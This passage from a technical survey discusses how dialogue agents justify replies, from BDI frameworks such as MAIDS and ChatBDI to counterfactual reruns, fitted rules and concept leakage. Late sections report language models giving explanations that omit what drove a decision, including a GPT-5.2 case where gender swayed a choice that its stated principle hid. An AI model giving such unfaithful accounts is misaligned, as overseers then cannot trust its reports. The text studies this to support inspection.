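Dennis and Oren's method lets the parties find out where they differ, but it doesn't settle who is right. *MAIDS* (Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues, 2023), a framework for building dialogue systems out of several BDI agents, lets people and agents argue about that. Its main example is a chatbot that helps hospital staff assign beds.

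The agents reason with argumentation schemes, which are reusable patterns of argument. The program stores them as defeasible rules, whose conclusions hold only until someone produces a good enough argument against them. One rule in the hospital system classes a bed as unsuitable if it is meant for a different level of care than the patient needs. An agent may assert a claim only if it has an acceptable argument for it. If somebody challenges the claim, the agent must justify it by presenting the rules and facts in that argument.

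Some challenges are about the meaning of a word or what somebody wants. MAIDS therefore divides the belief base into three parts: the argumentation schemes, an ontology (a formal vocabulary of the domain's categories and how they relate) and a theory of mind, which records what the agent thinks others believe, want and intend. A challenge to the ontology or the theory of mind can open a side dialogue, and the main argument stops until the side dialogue is over. If everyone agrees, the result becomes a shared commitment in the main argument, which otherwise continues without it.

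In the hospital example, an operator proposes bed 202b for a patient, and the chatbot calls it unsuitable. The operator asks why, which opens a side dialogue about what makes a bed suitable. After a question about age groups, a nurse proposes an exception: patients may share a room if they have the same gender and need the same type of care. The chatbot replies that bed 202b would still be unsuitable, because it is for minimal care and the patient needs intensive care. Everyone accepts this, and the chatbot later asks whether it may apply the nurse's exception when looking for another bed. It gets permission and suggests bed 201a.

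The nurse's objection to a reason changed the rules that the system used for its next suggestion, so information passed in both directions. A restaurant agent could use a side dialogue in the same way if a user complained that Da Marco was not in the centre. The dialogue might reveal that the agent's definition of "centre" extended to the railway station and the user's did not.

A side dialogue about mental states would suit the mistaken Tuesday booking even better. If the agent justified the booking with its belief that the user wanted Tuesday, the user could dispute that belief. MAIDS assumes that everyone knows their own mind, so when two parties disagree about what one of them wants, that party can settle the matter by saying what they want. Engelmann and colleagues specify these dialogues formally but leave their use in the hospital application to future work.

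Two members of the hospital's staff evaluated the chatbot. One had been a bed-management administrator for nine years, and the other was a doctor who had been medical coordinator for a year and had helped write a manual of bed-allocation rules that many Brazilian hospitals use. They worked with invented patients and beds, asked the chatbot to check allocations, suggest beds and explain its statements, then filled in a questionnaire. Both found its answers easy to understand, including its explanations of whether a bed was suitable.

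Two favourable opinions are weak evidence, because even if only half of all bed managers found the answers understandable, two chosen at random would both do so a quarter of the time. A more informative result is that some explanations did not match the reasons the hospital would have used, because the chatbot lacked rules about infections, health plans and information from the ward that had requested the bed. An explanation can be understandable and faithful to the agent's rules even when those rules are inadequate. The managers still asked for help with deploying the system, and Engelmann and colleagues planned to correct the rules and repeat the evaluation with historical data from the hospital.

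### When a language model words the reason

MAIDS puts its agents' answers into words with templates. Eva's generator first produces what Cohen and Galescu call a "clunky" sentence from the logical formula, and crowd workers or a language model then paraphrase it. Cohen and Galescu do not let a language model write replies by itself, because it is not sensitive to what the system intends to convey and may produce something untrue.

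*Let Me Talk to You!* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) gives the language model a larger role. Its framework, ChatBDI, lets people talk to existing agents written in Jason, a widely used implementation of AgentSpeak, without changing the agents' source code. While the agents are running, ChatBDI sends them additional plans for reporting their beliefs and other plans. The agents still use their own plans to decide what to do, and the language model translates between their formal messages and ordinary sentences.

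When a user asks how an agent deals with a certain event, ChatBDI requests the relevant plans from the agent, and the language model describes them. One of Gatti and colleagues' examples is a household robot that brings its owner beer, within limits meant to protect the owner's health. When a user asks how the owner gets a beer, ChatBDI describes the actions in each relevant plan. The user learns what the robot can do in various circumstances, but justifying a particular action would still require a record of which plan the robot used and which beliefs satisfied that plan's context.

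Even with such a record, the wording can change the reason. A language model that received the justification for the Tuesday booking might return any of these:

| Reworded justification | What has changed |
|---|---|
| "I booked Tuesday because you wanted to come that day." | The agent's belief has become a fact about the user, and three conditions are missing |
| "I booked Tuesday because I thought you wanted that day and Thursday was full." | There is a new reason, which the agent never considered |
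| "I booked a table because you asked for one." | The belief about the day is missing |

All three sound natural. The first leaves out "I believed", as people often do, but a manager who reads it in a log could conclude that the user had changed their mind. The second is the most harmful because it makes the mistake look like a sensible decision. The third is true, but it omits the only item that would have revealed the error.

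Gatti and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may distort what the agent intended, but how often this happens in ChatBDI is unknown. Their experiments cover only the opposite direction, from the user's sentences to messages for the agents. Averaged over the models they tried, the system found the right entry in the agent's vocabulary for 82.9% of sentences, identified the type of message for 63.6% and produced exactly the right content for 25.2%. The best models reached 87.3%, over 90% and 45%, respectively. Some of the content errors were trivial, such as a wrong capital letter.

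Errors in this direction can also interfere with an explanation, because the agent has to receive the user's question as a question. In one reported error, the system misclassified a request for information that contained the word "tell". Jason agents respond to a "tell" message by adding its content to their beliefs. If ChatBDI made this mistake with "Tell me if my table is on Tuesday", the user's question could give the restaurant agent a new belief that the table was on Tuesday.

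A developer could try to catch bad rewordings automatically by translating each sentence back into formal reasons and checking these against the record for additions and omissions. But the translation back also makes mistakes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rewordings change a reason, and that the translator recovers the exact content of the other 950 only 25.2% of the time, as in ChatBDI's tests. The check would reject about 711 good sentences, and even if it caught all 50 bad ones, 93% of its alarms would be false. A translator built for justifications might do much better, since justifications come from a small set of plans and beliefs.

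A simpler solution is for the program to write the clause that gives the reason, "because I believed that you wanted Tuesday", from a template and let the language model write the greeting, the apology and the offer to change the booking around it. Before sending the reply, the program can check that the clause appears word for word. This doesn't stop the model from adding a second reason elsewhere in the reply, but the user will at least see the belief that led to the wrong day.

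## How is a justification produced when a learned policy chose the reply?

A program can quote the context of a plan because a developer wrote it down, but a trained policy has no written condition to quote. *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback* (2018) describes a policy that is a small neural network. The network calculates a probability for each dialogue act from three inputs: a hidden summary of the conversation, the probabilities of candidate values for each slot, and a summary of the database results. Its weights determine the result, and no single weight represents a rule such as "a booking needs a day".

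The agent could justify a reply by listing its beliefs. After asking a user to confirm the day, it might say, "I asked because you want a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre, on Tuesday at 19:00, for eight people." The agent may have believed all of that, but the food and the price probably had no effect on the question. A faithful justification has to cite the beliefs that affected the reply, and the belief base doesn't record which ones did.

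### Changing a belief and running the policy again

An inspector can test whether a belief mattered by changing one entry in a copy of the belief state, running the policy on the copy and comparing the acts, as described earlier. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2009 method that tests each feature of a state separately, with the others fixed, and returns the most relevant one.

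Testing beliefs one at a time can miss the reason altogether. Suppose training has produced a policy that asks for confirmation if its confidence in the day is below 0.8 or the party is larger than six, and otherwise books. Nobody wrote this rule, and the inspector doesn't know it. The agent has a confidence of 0.61 and a party of eight, and it asks for confirmation. The inspector could run the policy on these belief states:

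| Confidence in the day | Party size | Act |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 (actual) | 8 (actual) | Ask for confirmation |
| 0.95 | 8 | Ask for confirmation |
| 0.61 | 4 | Ask for confirmation |
| 0.95 | 4 | Book |

Raising only the confidence or reducing only the party size doesn't stop the agent from asking, because each original belief was enough by itself to make it ask. An inspector who tested only these single changes would wrongly conclude that neither belief mattered.

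Research on formal explanations has exact terms for this situation. Let b be the actual belief state and π(b) the act. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of beliefs S that fixes the act whatever the other beliefs are:

π(b′) = π(b) for every b′ that matches b on S

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set C whose members, when changed, can alter the act:

π(b′) ≠ π(b) for some b′ that matches b outside C

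In the example, the confidence and the party size are each a sufficient reason, and the only contrastive explanation contains both. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that the two kinds of explanation determine each other, since every contrastive explanation must share a member with every sufficient reason. A change that left even one sufficient reason untouched would not alter the act. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives a small example of the opposite pattern, where testing one feature at a time works well because the decision depends on two features together and changing either one can reverse it.

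The wording of a justification should reflect the difference. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) allows the word "because" only when a decision has a single sufficient reason. By that standard, the agent can't say it asked because the party was large. It can say, "I would have asked even for a party of four, because I wasn't sure of the day." Once the party is small, the uncertainty is the only sufficient reason left.

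The inspector's choice of new values also matters. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) points out that altering the beliefs in a contrastive explanation is certain to change the decision only if they are altered in the right way. For example, the agent would still ask if the inspector reduced the party from eight to seven and raised the confidence to 0.7.

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) searches systematically for the nearest state in which the agent would act differently. The search starts from the actual state and tries every state one step away, then two, and so on until the act changes. Each step changes a number by one unit or switches one category, such as the day. If the restaurant agent's confidence starts at 0.6 and each step changes either confidence by 0.1 or the party size by one guest, the nearest state in which it books has a confidence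 of 0.8 and a party of six, four steps away. The search also maps the connected region around the actual state where the act stays the same.

In one of the simple grid games used to test the method, a trained taxi agent picks up a passenger at its current location. The region for that act contained only three states, which differed only in the destination, so the agent was evidently ignoring the passenger's destination and attending to the passenger's location. For a trained agent driving towards a passenger, the region contained 125 states. A half-trained agent in the same position drove the wrong way, and any single step changed its act.

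The program queries the policy itself, so its findings are exact for the states it tries. But it assumes that the policy always returns the same act for the same state, and the number of states to try grows quickly with the number of slots changed. A tracker with 30 slots and ten alternative values for each has 300 ways to change one slot, 43,500 ways to change two and about four million ways to change three. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied such explanations to learned policies only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

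In dialogue, some beliefs depend on others. If an inspector changes Tuesday to Thursday but leaves the database results for Tuesday in place, the policy receives a combination that may never have occurred in training, so its act is weak evidence of what it would do for a user who wanted Thursday. The inspector should repeat the database search for Thursday and remember that the policy may also receive information that bypasses the beliefs.

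### Fitting readable rules to the policy

Reruns explain one reply at a time. To describe the policy more generally, a developer can run it on many belief states, record the acts it chooses, and train a set of readable rules or a decision tree to predict them. The justification for a reply is then the rule that applied, or the path through the tree.

Developers usually judge such a model by its agreement with the policy, the share of turns for which both give the same act. Suppose that fitting the policy above produces only one rule: ask for confirmation if the confidence is below 0.8, and otherwise book. In a test on 1,000 turns, the developer might find:

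| Kind of turn | Turns | Policy | Fitted rule | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to six guests | 940 | Depends on confidence | The same | 940 |
| More than six, confidence below 0.8 | 10 | Ask | Ask | 10 |
| More than six, confidence 0.8 or higher | 50 | Ask | Book | 0 |

Overall agreement is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%, but for parties of more than six it is 10 out of 60, or about 17%.

Even when the rule and the policy agree, the rule can give an incomplete reason. For the party of eight with a confidence of 0.61, it correctly predicts the question and attributes it to doubt about the day. A developer who took this as the whole reason might install a better speech recogniser and wrongly expect the agent to stop asking large parties to confirm.

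The developer can reduce this risk by measuring agreement separately for each kind of turn, and by generating belief states that are rare in the logs. Another option is to use readable rules as the policy, so that the rules directly cause the behaviour and there is no second model whose output could differ. *Resource Constrained Dialog Policy Learning via Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming* (2020) did this with a system called DILOG. One of its learned rules is that the system should request a slot if the user's task needs it and its value is unknown. DILOG scored above 99% on the standard measures of whether it chose the right acts and details, but its rules still failed on an uncommon turn. In that case, a user corrected an earlier food preference and the system did nothing when it should have searched the database again.

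### Questioning the policy about a rule

A developer who suspects that a rule fails on some kind of turn can question the learned policy about it. *Interrogating the Black Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves, 2021) describes a formal exchange of questions and answers for doing this. A program called the investigator starts from a stated policy, such as a company's written requirement, and selects topics to ask about. A second program, the suspect, runs the learned system on relevant inputs and reports a property of each output. Two reports conflict if their inputs are similar but the reported properties differ.

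Aler Tubella and colleagues use a film recommender as their example. The stated policy is that an independent action film with a female director must lead to recommendations from at least ten genres. The investigator asks about the three conditions separately and in every combination, which makes seven topics. The suspect made ten reports about films with a female director, and seven of them conflicted with at least one other report. A largest possible set of reports without a conflict could be selected in four ways. One report of high variety appeared in only one of those sets, which they treat as weak evidence for it.

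In the restaurant example, an investigator could check the fitted rule by testing the policy on large parties when its confidence in the day is high. The policy would ask for confirmation every time, which would refute the rule. Averages over ordinary turns might never reveal this. However, the result depends on which inputs the developer counts as similar. If parties of six and seven count as similar, a consistent policy with a threshold between them will appear to contradict itself. The exchange also tests only whether a rule holds, not why. An agent could comply with "always confirm for large parties" because large parties tend to book on busy evenings and the policy responds to the evening.

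### Reasoning chains inside a dialogue system

A fitted rule comes from a second model, trained after the policy. Earlier work built the reasons into the system that writes the reply. In *An Interpretable Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Framework for Task-Oriented Dialogue Generation*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a network to support the names it mentions with chains of facts from a database.

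In one of their examples, a user asks for a restaurant near Palm Beach. The network first proposes five hypotheses about places located there. A second component then tries to support each hypothesis with a chain. For a restaurant called Golden House, the chain is that it is next to Preston Market, which is in Williamstown, which is in Herb Garden, which is in Palm Beach. Each hypothesis gets a score:

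α = minᵢ maxⱼ exp(−d(linkᵢ, factⱼ))

Here d is the distance between the network's numerical representations of a link and a stored fact. The formula scores each link by its closest stored fact, and the chain gets the score of its weakest link. If every link matches a stored fact exactly, the score is 1. If one link is at a distance of 1 from its nearest fact, the score falls to about 0.37, even if all the others match exactly.

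Yang and colleagues measured entity F1, the F1 score for the names and details in the replies. Their system scored 64.5 on SMD, a collection of dialogues about navigation, weather and appointments, and 37.2 on MultiWOZ 2.1. The best earlier system in the comparison scored 62.7 and 35.1. When they removed the component that builds the chains, their system's scores fell to 59.4 and 30.5, so that component affected the replies.

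That doesn't make every chain faithful. The system chooses each word by mixing the chain scores with the output of an ordinary language component, so a name can enter the reply without much support from its chain. The chains can also favour the wrong answer. When a user asked for their home address, the system gave a wrong street a score of 0.78 and the right one 0.41. People rated 300 replies for correctness, fluency and human likeness, but didn't rate the chains. A chain that supports Golden House explains why the reply names that restaurant, but not why the agent made a recommendation when it could have asked about price first.

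### A language model that explains another policy

Most learned policies produce no such chains. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) developed a way to explain policies of any kind. They trained a decision tree to copy the policy, including in states that the tree's own choices led to, so that it also learned what the policy would do after the tree had made a mistake. For each action, they gave the path through the tree to a language model, which turned it into an explanation.

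The main test was a simulated rescue mission in a building with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic helps victims. The agents followed hand-written strategies, so the correct reasons were available for comparison. One strategy was to search all the rooms first, another to rescue victims as soon as possible, and a third to walk a fixed route and ignore everything else. In ambiguous states, searching and rescuing agents would take the same action. GPT-4 wrote explanations from the tree path, from examples of the agent's states and actions, or from neither, and an expert checked how often they identified the right strategy:

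| Strategy and situation | Tree path | Examples of behaviour | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, ambiguous state | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Rescue, ambiguous state | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Rescue, distant goal | 70% | 75% | 25% |
| Fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the tree path, GPT-4 tended to assume that an agent on a rescue mission was trying to rescue people, which was true only of the rescuing agents. A language model asked to explain a restaurant agent might likewise attribute any question about the day to uncertainty, since that is the usual reason for asking. The percentages for searching and rescuing come from only 20 explanations each, but the gap between 90% and 0% is too large to be due to chance.

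In a study of 29 people, participants predicted the agent's next action significantly better with explanations based on the tree path than with no explanation or with explanations based on examples of behaviour. Only the direction of these effects is clear, because the paper's main text and appendix assign the effect sizes to different comparisons. However, participants did not prefer the path-based explanations to the example-based ones, and some accepted explanations that they recognised as not matching the agent's strategy. They also could not reliably spot false statements in the explanations.

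An explanation of this kind can be wrong because the tree differs from the policy, or because the language model adds to the path or leaves part of it out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is not guaranteed to describe the policy's actual decision process, but argue that a rough account can still be useful if it captures the agent's general behaviour. That may be enough for a diner who wants to know what to expect, but a developer looking for the cause of one wrong booking needs to know how the policy actually made that decision.

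### Choosing which features to show

When several beliefs influenced an act, the agent has to decide which of them to mention. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, base that choice on what an observer would infer. The agent keeps a model of the observer that has the same structure as its own. Among the possible selections of features m, it chooses

m̂ = argmaxₘ log P(π | s, m)

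where P is the observer's estimated probability that the agent is following policy π, given the state s and the selection m. A selection is good if it helps the observer to recognise the policy.

In the test, an agent moved through tunnels with coloured cells, and its policy rewarded it for walking on red ones. It mostly highlighted red cells and obstacles, and left out cells of other colours because those would have suggested a different policy. These results are preliminary and qualitative. The paper's numbers are for a related method, in which the agent changes its behaviour to make its policy easier to recognise. At the strongest setting, a measure of how recognisable the policy was rose from 0.30 to 0.51, but the agent's chance of getting through a tunnel without hitting an obstacle fell from 0.99 to 0.87. Highlighting features avoids this drop because the agent doesn't have to act differently.

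A helpful selection of reasons can still be incomplete. If an observer already expects any restaurant agent to check a day it didn't hear clearly, mentioning the party of eight would be more informative, because it would reveal the part of the policy that the observer didn't expect. But the justification would then omit the agent's doubt about the day, which was enough by itself to produce the reply, and a user might conclude that the agent was sure of Tuesday.

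### Reasons that a language model writes for its own reply

In an assistant built on a language model, the model that chose the reply can also write the reason for it. This requires no tree or search, and the result reads well. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such reasons are questionable because the model generates them like any other text, without access to information about how it reached its decision. It also notes that asking a model for an explanation can worsen its answers, so developers should check that asking for a reason hasn't changed the reply.

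*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) requires these reasons to mention a factor if and only if it influenced the decision. To test this, a program adds a detail to the prompt, then checks whether the decision changes and whether the model's explanation mentions the detail. The correlation between influence and mention over many prompts measures how faithful the explanations are. Suppose an added detail changes the act in 100 of 200 conversations. If the agent mentions it in 40 of those 100 and in 10 of the others, it omits the detail in 60% of the conversations where it mattered, and the correlation is about 0.35. An agent that always listed every belief would omit nothing, but its lists would not show which beliefs mattered.

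The paper uses this standard as a training reward. The reward has to guard against two shortcuts, mentioning everything and letting every added detail influence the decision. The second would make the explanations accurate by making the decisions worse.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured something slightly different, namely whether a model's explanation helps others to predict what it will do in a similar case. They used 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Most described a person or a patient, and the two questions in such a pair differed in at most two details. Five other language models saw the answer to one question and predicted the answer to the other, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

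(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, the result is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. For the 18 models in the study, it ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. A model's explanations of its own answers also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. This is compatible with the doubts above, because an answer and a reason produced by the same weights can be related even if the model keeps no record of how it decided.

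The explanations could also mislead. For 5.8% to 15.1% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 considered a car that would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, so gender had affected the choice even though the explanation didn't mention it.

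These percentages measure omissions only indirectly. An explanation can also mislead by stating a false principle, and an omission goes unnoticed if the second question leaves the omitted detail unchanged. The questions were also single yes-or-no decisions, most of them based on tables of data, and all 18 models are older than the leading ones of late 2026. The rate could be higher or lower for a restaurant agent that looks things up and talks over several turns.

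### What each method needs and how to test it

The methods differ in how much access they require and in what a tester has to check:

| Method | What it needs | How to test whether the reason is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Changing beliefs and rerunning | A policy that the inspector can run on edited belief states | The reruns are the test, but only for the combinations tried |
| Fitted rules or tree | Many belief states with the policy's acts | Measure agreement on new turns, separately for rare kinds |
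| Reasoning chains | A system trained to build them, and a database of facts | Remove a fact that the chain uses and see whether the reply changes |
| Language model with a tree path | A fitted tree and a language model | Test the tree, then compare each sentence with the path |
| Selected features | The policy and a model of the observer | Change the features shown, then the ones left out |
| Self-written reasons | Only the model that replied | Change what the reason cites and what it omits, and rerun |

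An explanation can improve predictions of an agent's behaviour by describing a habit without giving its cause, so prediction is a weaker test of an explanation than it seems. In the rescue simulation, GPT-4 often predicted the next step of the agent on the fixed route from examples of its movements, but it never identified why the agent was taking that step.

A tester can avoid this problem by starting with a policy whose reasons are known. *Pando* (2026) trains language models to make decisions according to randomly generated decision trees. Each case has ten named fields, such as a film's release year, and the tree uses one to four of them. The tester can then compare an explanation with the fields that should determine the decision. A developer could do the same for dialogue by training a restaurant agent to confirm the day when a booking is uncertain or large, then checking which methods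 recover both conditions. A method that passes this test could still fail on an ordinary policy, which may depend on its inputs in ways that no short tree can describe.

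## What do the beliefs leave hidden about a learned policy?

Most methods of explaining a learned policy look for the cause of a reply among the agent's beliefs. They can miss the cause if the policy also responds to something else. The beliefs are the policy's whole input only if

π(a|b, h) = π(a|b) for every conversation history h

where a is a dialogue act, b is the belief state and h is everything the user and the agent have said so far. In other words, once the beliefs are fixed, it makes no difference how the conversation arrived at them. If the policy also receives database results, b has to include those as well.

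### Two conversations with the same beliefs

A tester can check this condition with two conversations that end in the same belief state. Suppose one user asks for a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre. Another asks for a cheap Chinese restaurant in the centre, learns that there isn't one, and says, "Oh well, Italian then." Both conversations end with the belief that the user wants a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre, and the database returns the same restaurants. But the policy offers a restaurant with probability 0.9 after the first conversation and 0.4 after the second.

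The beliefs are identical, so they can't account for the difference. Something else affects the choice, perhaps the words "oh well". An inspector who saw both kinds of conversation equally often and read only the beliefs would conclude that the agent makes an offer 65% of the time, which is wrong for both users.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives a general measure of such leaks, I(Y; X | C), the information that an input X provides about an output Y beyond what the named concepts C provide. For a dialogue agent, this is I(a; h | b), the information that the conversation history h provides about the action a beyond what the beliefs b provide. In the example, someone who knows only the beliefs has about 0.93 bits of uncertainty about whether the agent will make an offer. Knowing the history as well reduces this to 0.72 bits on average, so the history provides about 0.21 bits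 of additional information.

If the tester can read the policy's probabilities, one run of each conversation is enough. Otherwise, the tester has to count acts over repeated runs. Twenty runs of each conversation would produce about 18 offers in one and 8 in the other, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. To distinguish a probability of 0.9 from one of 0.85, the tester would need at least 330 runs of each.

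One such pair can disprove the condition. Developers can't show that it holds for every history by finding matching pairs, however many they find. They can guarantee it only by giving the policy no access to the transcript.

### Models that write beliefs and then reread the conversation

Many dialogue models don't have that guarantee. Hosseini-Asl, McCann and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained one language model, SimpleTOD, to write the belief state, the act and the reply in sequence. It chooses the act as follows:

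Aₜ = SimpleTOD([Cₜ, Bₜ, Dₜ])

Here Bₜ is the belief state the model has just written, Dₜ is a summary of the database results, and Cₜ is the whole conversation. "Oh well" can therefore affect the act even though no slot records it.

The log of such a system can also include information that had no effect on the agent's choices. The SimpleTOD version with the best combined score on MultiWOZ 2.1 did not receive the database results. It provided everything the user asked for in 70.5% of conversations, compared with 67.1% for a version that received the number of matches. An inspector who saw "two matching restaurants" beside an offer in the first version's log could wrongly conclude that the search had prompted the offer.

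In *Mars* (2022), one network encodes the conversation, a second turns the encoding into a belief state, and a third turns the same encoding into an act and a reply. Because the belief state and the reply both come from that encoding, they can agree even if the reply doesn't depend on the belief state.

A model may even ignore text that it receives just before it replies. *Probing Commonsense Explanation in Dialogue Response Generation* (2021) compared how probable models found a reply after a sensible explanation and after a corrupted one. Most of the models assigned the reply about the same probability even when the explanation was gibberish. These were older models for everyday conversation, and an explanation is not a belief state, so the experiment shows only that a model can ignore such text.

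Dokme and Heck's experiments come closer to the test with two conversations. For each of eight language models, they built 214 pairs of conversations in which the user mentioned the same value at the same point. The value stayed in force in one conversation, but the user later replaced it in the other. They then hid the first mention and measured how far the model's preference for that value over its replacement fell. The average fall in log-probability was 14.66 when the value was still in force and 6.31 when the user had replaced it.

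In the second case, the correct belief state contains the new value whether or not the old words are visible. The old words should therefore have made no difference, but they kept a little under half of their influence. These models don't write a belief state, so the experiment doesn't show how much writing one would help.

A model can also have the right belief and act against it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a language model move through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three of the failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose it anyway. They obtained these reports by asking separate questions, so the model may not have used the same information when it chose.

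Okcu and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activations at 3,194 decisions, and compared each action with the best one given those beliefs. The average loss in value fell from 0.467 without reasoning to 0.268 with reasoning, although the estimated beliefs became less certain. Better beliefs therefore don't explain the improvement. The size of the loss also depends on an estimate of what the model was trying to achieve. That estimate was fairly poor, and with reasoning it predicted only 45.2% of new choices among four directions.

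### Information hidden inside a belief

If a developer removes the transcript and gives the policy only the belief state, the condition holds, but a belief can still contain more information than its name suggests. Researchers have studied this problem in concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts from an input and then predict the answer from those concepts. For example, a model might identify a bird's wing colour and beak shape in a photograph and use them to predict the species.

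The concept values are often probabilities, and small differences between them can encode information other than the concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that classified people as male or female. It encoded the name of a basketball team in its value for the concept "young", because the team name helped it classify them correctly.

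Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, explain how training encourages this. When developers train both stages together, the program minimises

λ × (error in the concepts) + (error in the answer)

If λ is small, the model can reduce the total loss by storing useful extra information in the concepts, even if this makes them slightly less accurate. The same could happen in a restaurant agent whose tracker and policy are trained together. The tracker might give Thursday a probability of 0.81 after a cheerful request and 0.84 after an irritated one. A person would read both as "probably Thursday", but the policy could learn to treat 0.84 as a sign of irritation.

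Accuracy scores don't reveal such a leak. Parisini and colleagues compared two models on the same artificial dataset:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the concepts | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy of the answers | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Accuracy lost when given the true concepts | 0 points | 30.1 points |

The last row shows the results when the true concepts replaced the predicted ones. The second model did much worse than a classifier trained on true concepts, because the true values lacked the extra information it relied on. A dialogue agent could likewise track nearly every slot correctly and still leak extra information through its beliefs. Correcting a belief by hand might then make the agent's reply worse.

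*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a representation sufficient if it keeps all the information about the thing it represents, and minimal if it contains nothing else. The usual scores for belief tracking measure something close to sufficiency, but an inspector who wants to explain a reply from the beliefs also needs them to be minimal.

### One act in one belief state

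Even if every belief is a yes or no and the policy receives no other input, one turn shows only what the policy did in one belief state. Twenty yes-or-no beliefs allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states. A log of 10,000 seven-turn conversations would cover at most 70,000 of them, or under 7%, and probably far fewer, since many users ask for similar things. NatBDI's fallback policy has the same problem.

The inspector learns much more from reading a written plan context, which is a single line. If it requires four of the twenty beliefs to be true, the plan is available in the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 states where all four are true and unavailable in the rest.

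A program could run a copy of the learned policy on all the states. At 1,000 states per second, this would take about 17 minutes and produce a table with over a million rows, which somebody would still have to summarise. A tracker with 30 slots, each empty or holding one of ten values, has 11³⁰ states (about 1.7 × 10³¹), too many for any program to list.

A tester can instead sample states. If the policy never books without a confirmed day in 3,000 random states, the tester can be 95% confident that it would book without one in fewer than 0.1% of all states. With twenty beliefs, that could still be about 1,000 states, and real users might reach those more often than random sampling does.

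A learned policy often chooses the same act in similar states, but it can also learn connections that nobody would guess. *Conditional Generation and Snapshot Learning in Neural Dialogue Systems* (2016) reports better results when the network that produced replies received a summary of the belief state instead of the full one. The paper suggests that the full version may have encouraged the network to learn false associations from limited data.

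A restaurant agent might learn to confirm the day more often for Italian food because many of the Italian bookings in its training data came over bad phone lines. A justification that cited the belief that the food is Italian would then be faithful, since that belief would affect the agent's question. But the user still wouldn't know why the type of food affects whether the agent confirms the day.

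### Why the policy came to behave this way

The belief base has no entry for the bad phone lines, which were part of the policy's training. The reason for a reply is what led the policy to choose it at that turn, while the policy's training, including the example conversations, the reward and the simulated user, explains why it behaves that way in general.

The reward example from the first section shows how far apart these reasons can be. With +10 or −10 for a booking and −1 for a question, the threshold for booking without asking was 95%. If each question cost 3 points, it would fall to 85%. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the user wants Thursday:

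| Cost of a question | Expected value of booking at once | Value of asking first | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Ask |
| 3 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 | 10 − 3 = 7 | Book |

The belief state is the same in both rows. The second agent could truthfully say, "I booked because I was 90% sure you wanted Thursday", but this wouldn't explain why 90% was enough. It was enough because a developer set the penalty for asking a question at 3.

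A third agent might have learned without any reward, by imitating staff who always checked when they were less than 95% sure. It would choose between booking and asking exactly as the first agent does, so changing their beliefs and running them again would never distinguish the two. The difference matters if the restaurant wants fewer questions, because the developer would have to change the reward for the first agent and the example conversations for the third.

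A developer needs a record of the training data, the reward, the simulator and the policy version to investigate these causes. Even then, the developer would have to retrain the policy without the conversations from bad phone lines to show that those lines caused the odd behaviour. Retraining usually takes far more computation than rerunning one turn.

### Calling a data structure a belief

The word "belief" can make an agent seem better understood than it is. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) warned AI researchers about the names they gave to parts of their programs. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, lists "wishful mnemonics" among the three mistakes the paper focuses on. Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics* applies the term to names such as GOAL or BELIEVE that researchers choose without evidence that the component does what the word implies.

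If a developer renames *requested(day, tuesday)* to *x17(q4, q9)* throughout the program, the agent will behave exactly as before, because the English words only help the reader. Whether the entry works like a belief depends on what the program does with it. It should change when the user provides new evidence and, together with the agent's goals, affect what the agent does.

The entry can pass this test in one part of a program and fail it in another. In the plan-based restaurant agent, the stored day determines whether the booking plan is available and which day the agent books. In SimpleTOD, the belief state determines the database query, but a separate experiment is needed to show whether it also affects the act.

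Readers also expect a belief to have consequences. Someone who believes that a guest is vegetarian, for example, won't recommend a steakhouse. But an agent might store *diet(vegetarian)* and use it only to filter a menu, because its policy never learned to connect the entry with the choice of restaurant. An inspector who read the entry would wrongly assume that the agent had considered the guest's diet when choosing a restaurant. Besides reading the entry's name, the inspector has to find out which of the expected consequences the program produces.

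### Forcing all information through the beliefs

People who favour explicit beliefs can accept all this and reply that designers can close these gaps. A designer can make the beliefs the policy's only input, test whether the beliefs leak information and restrict what the policy may do.

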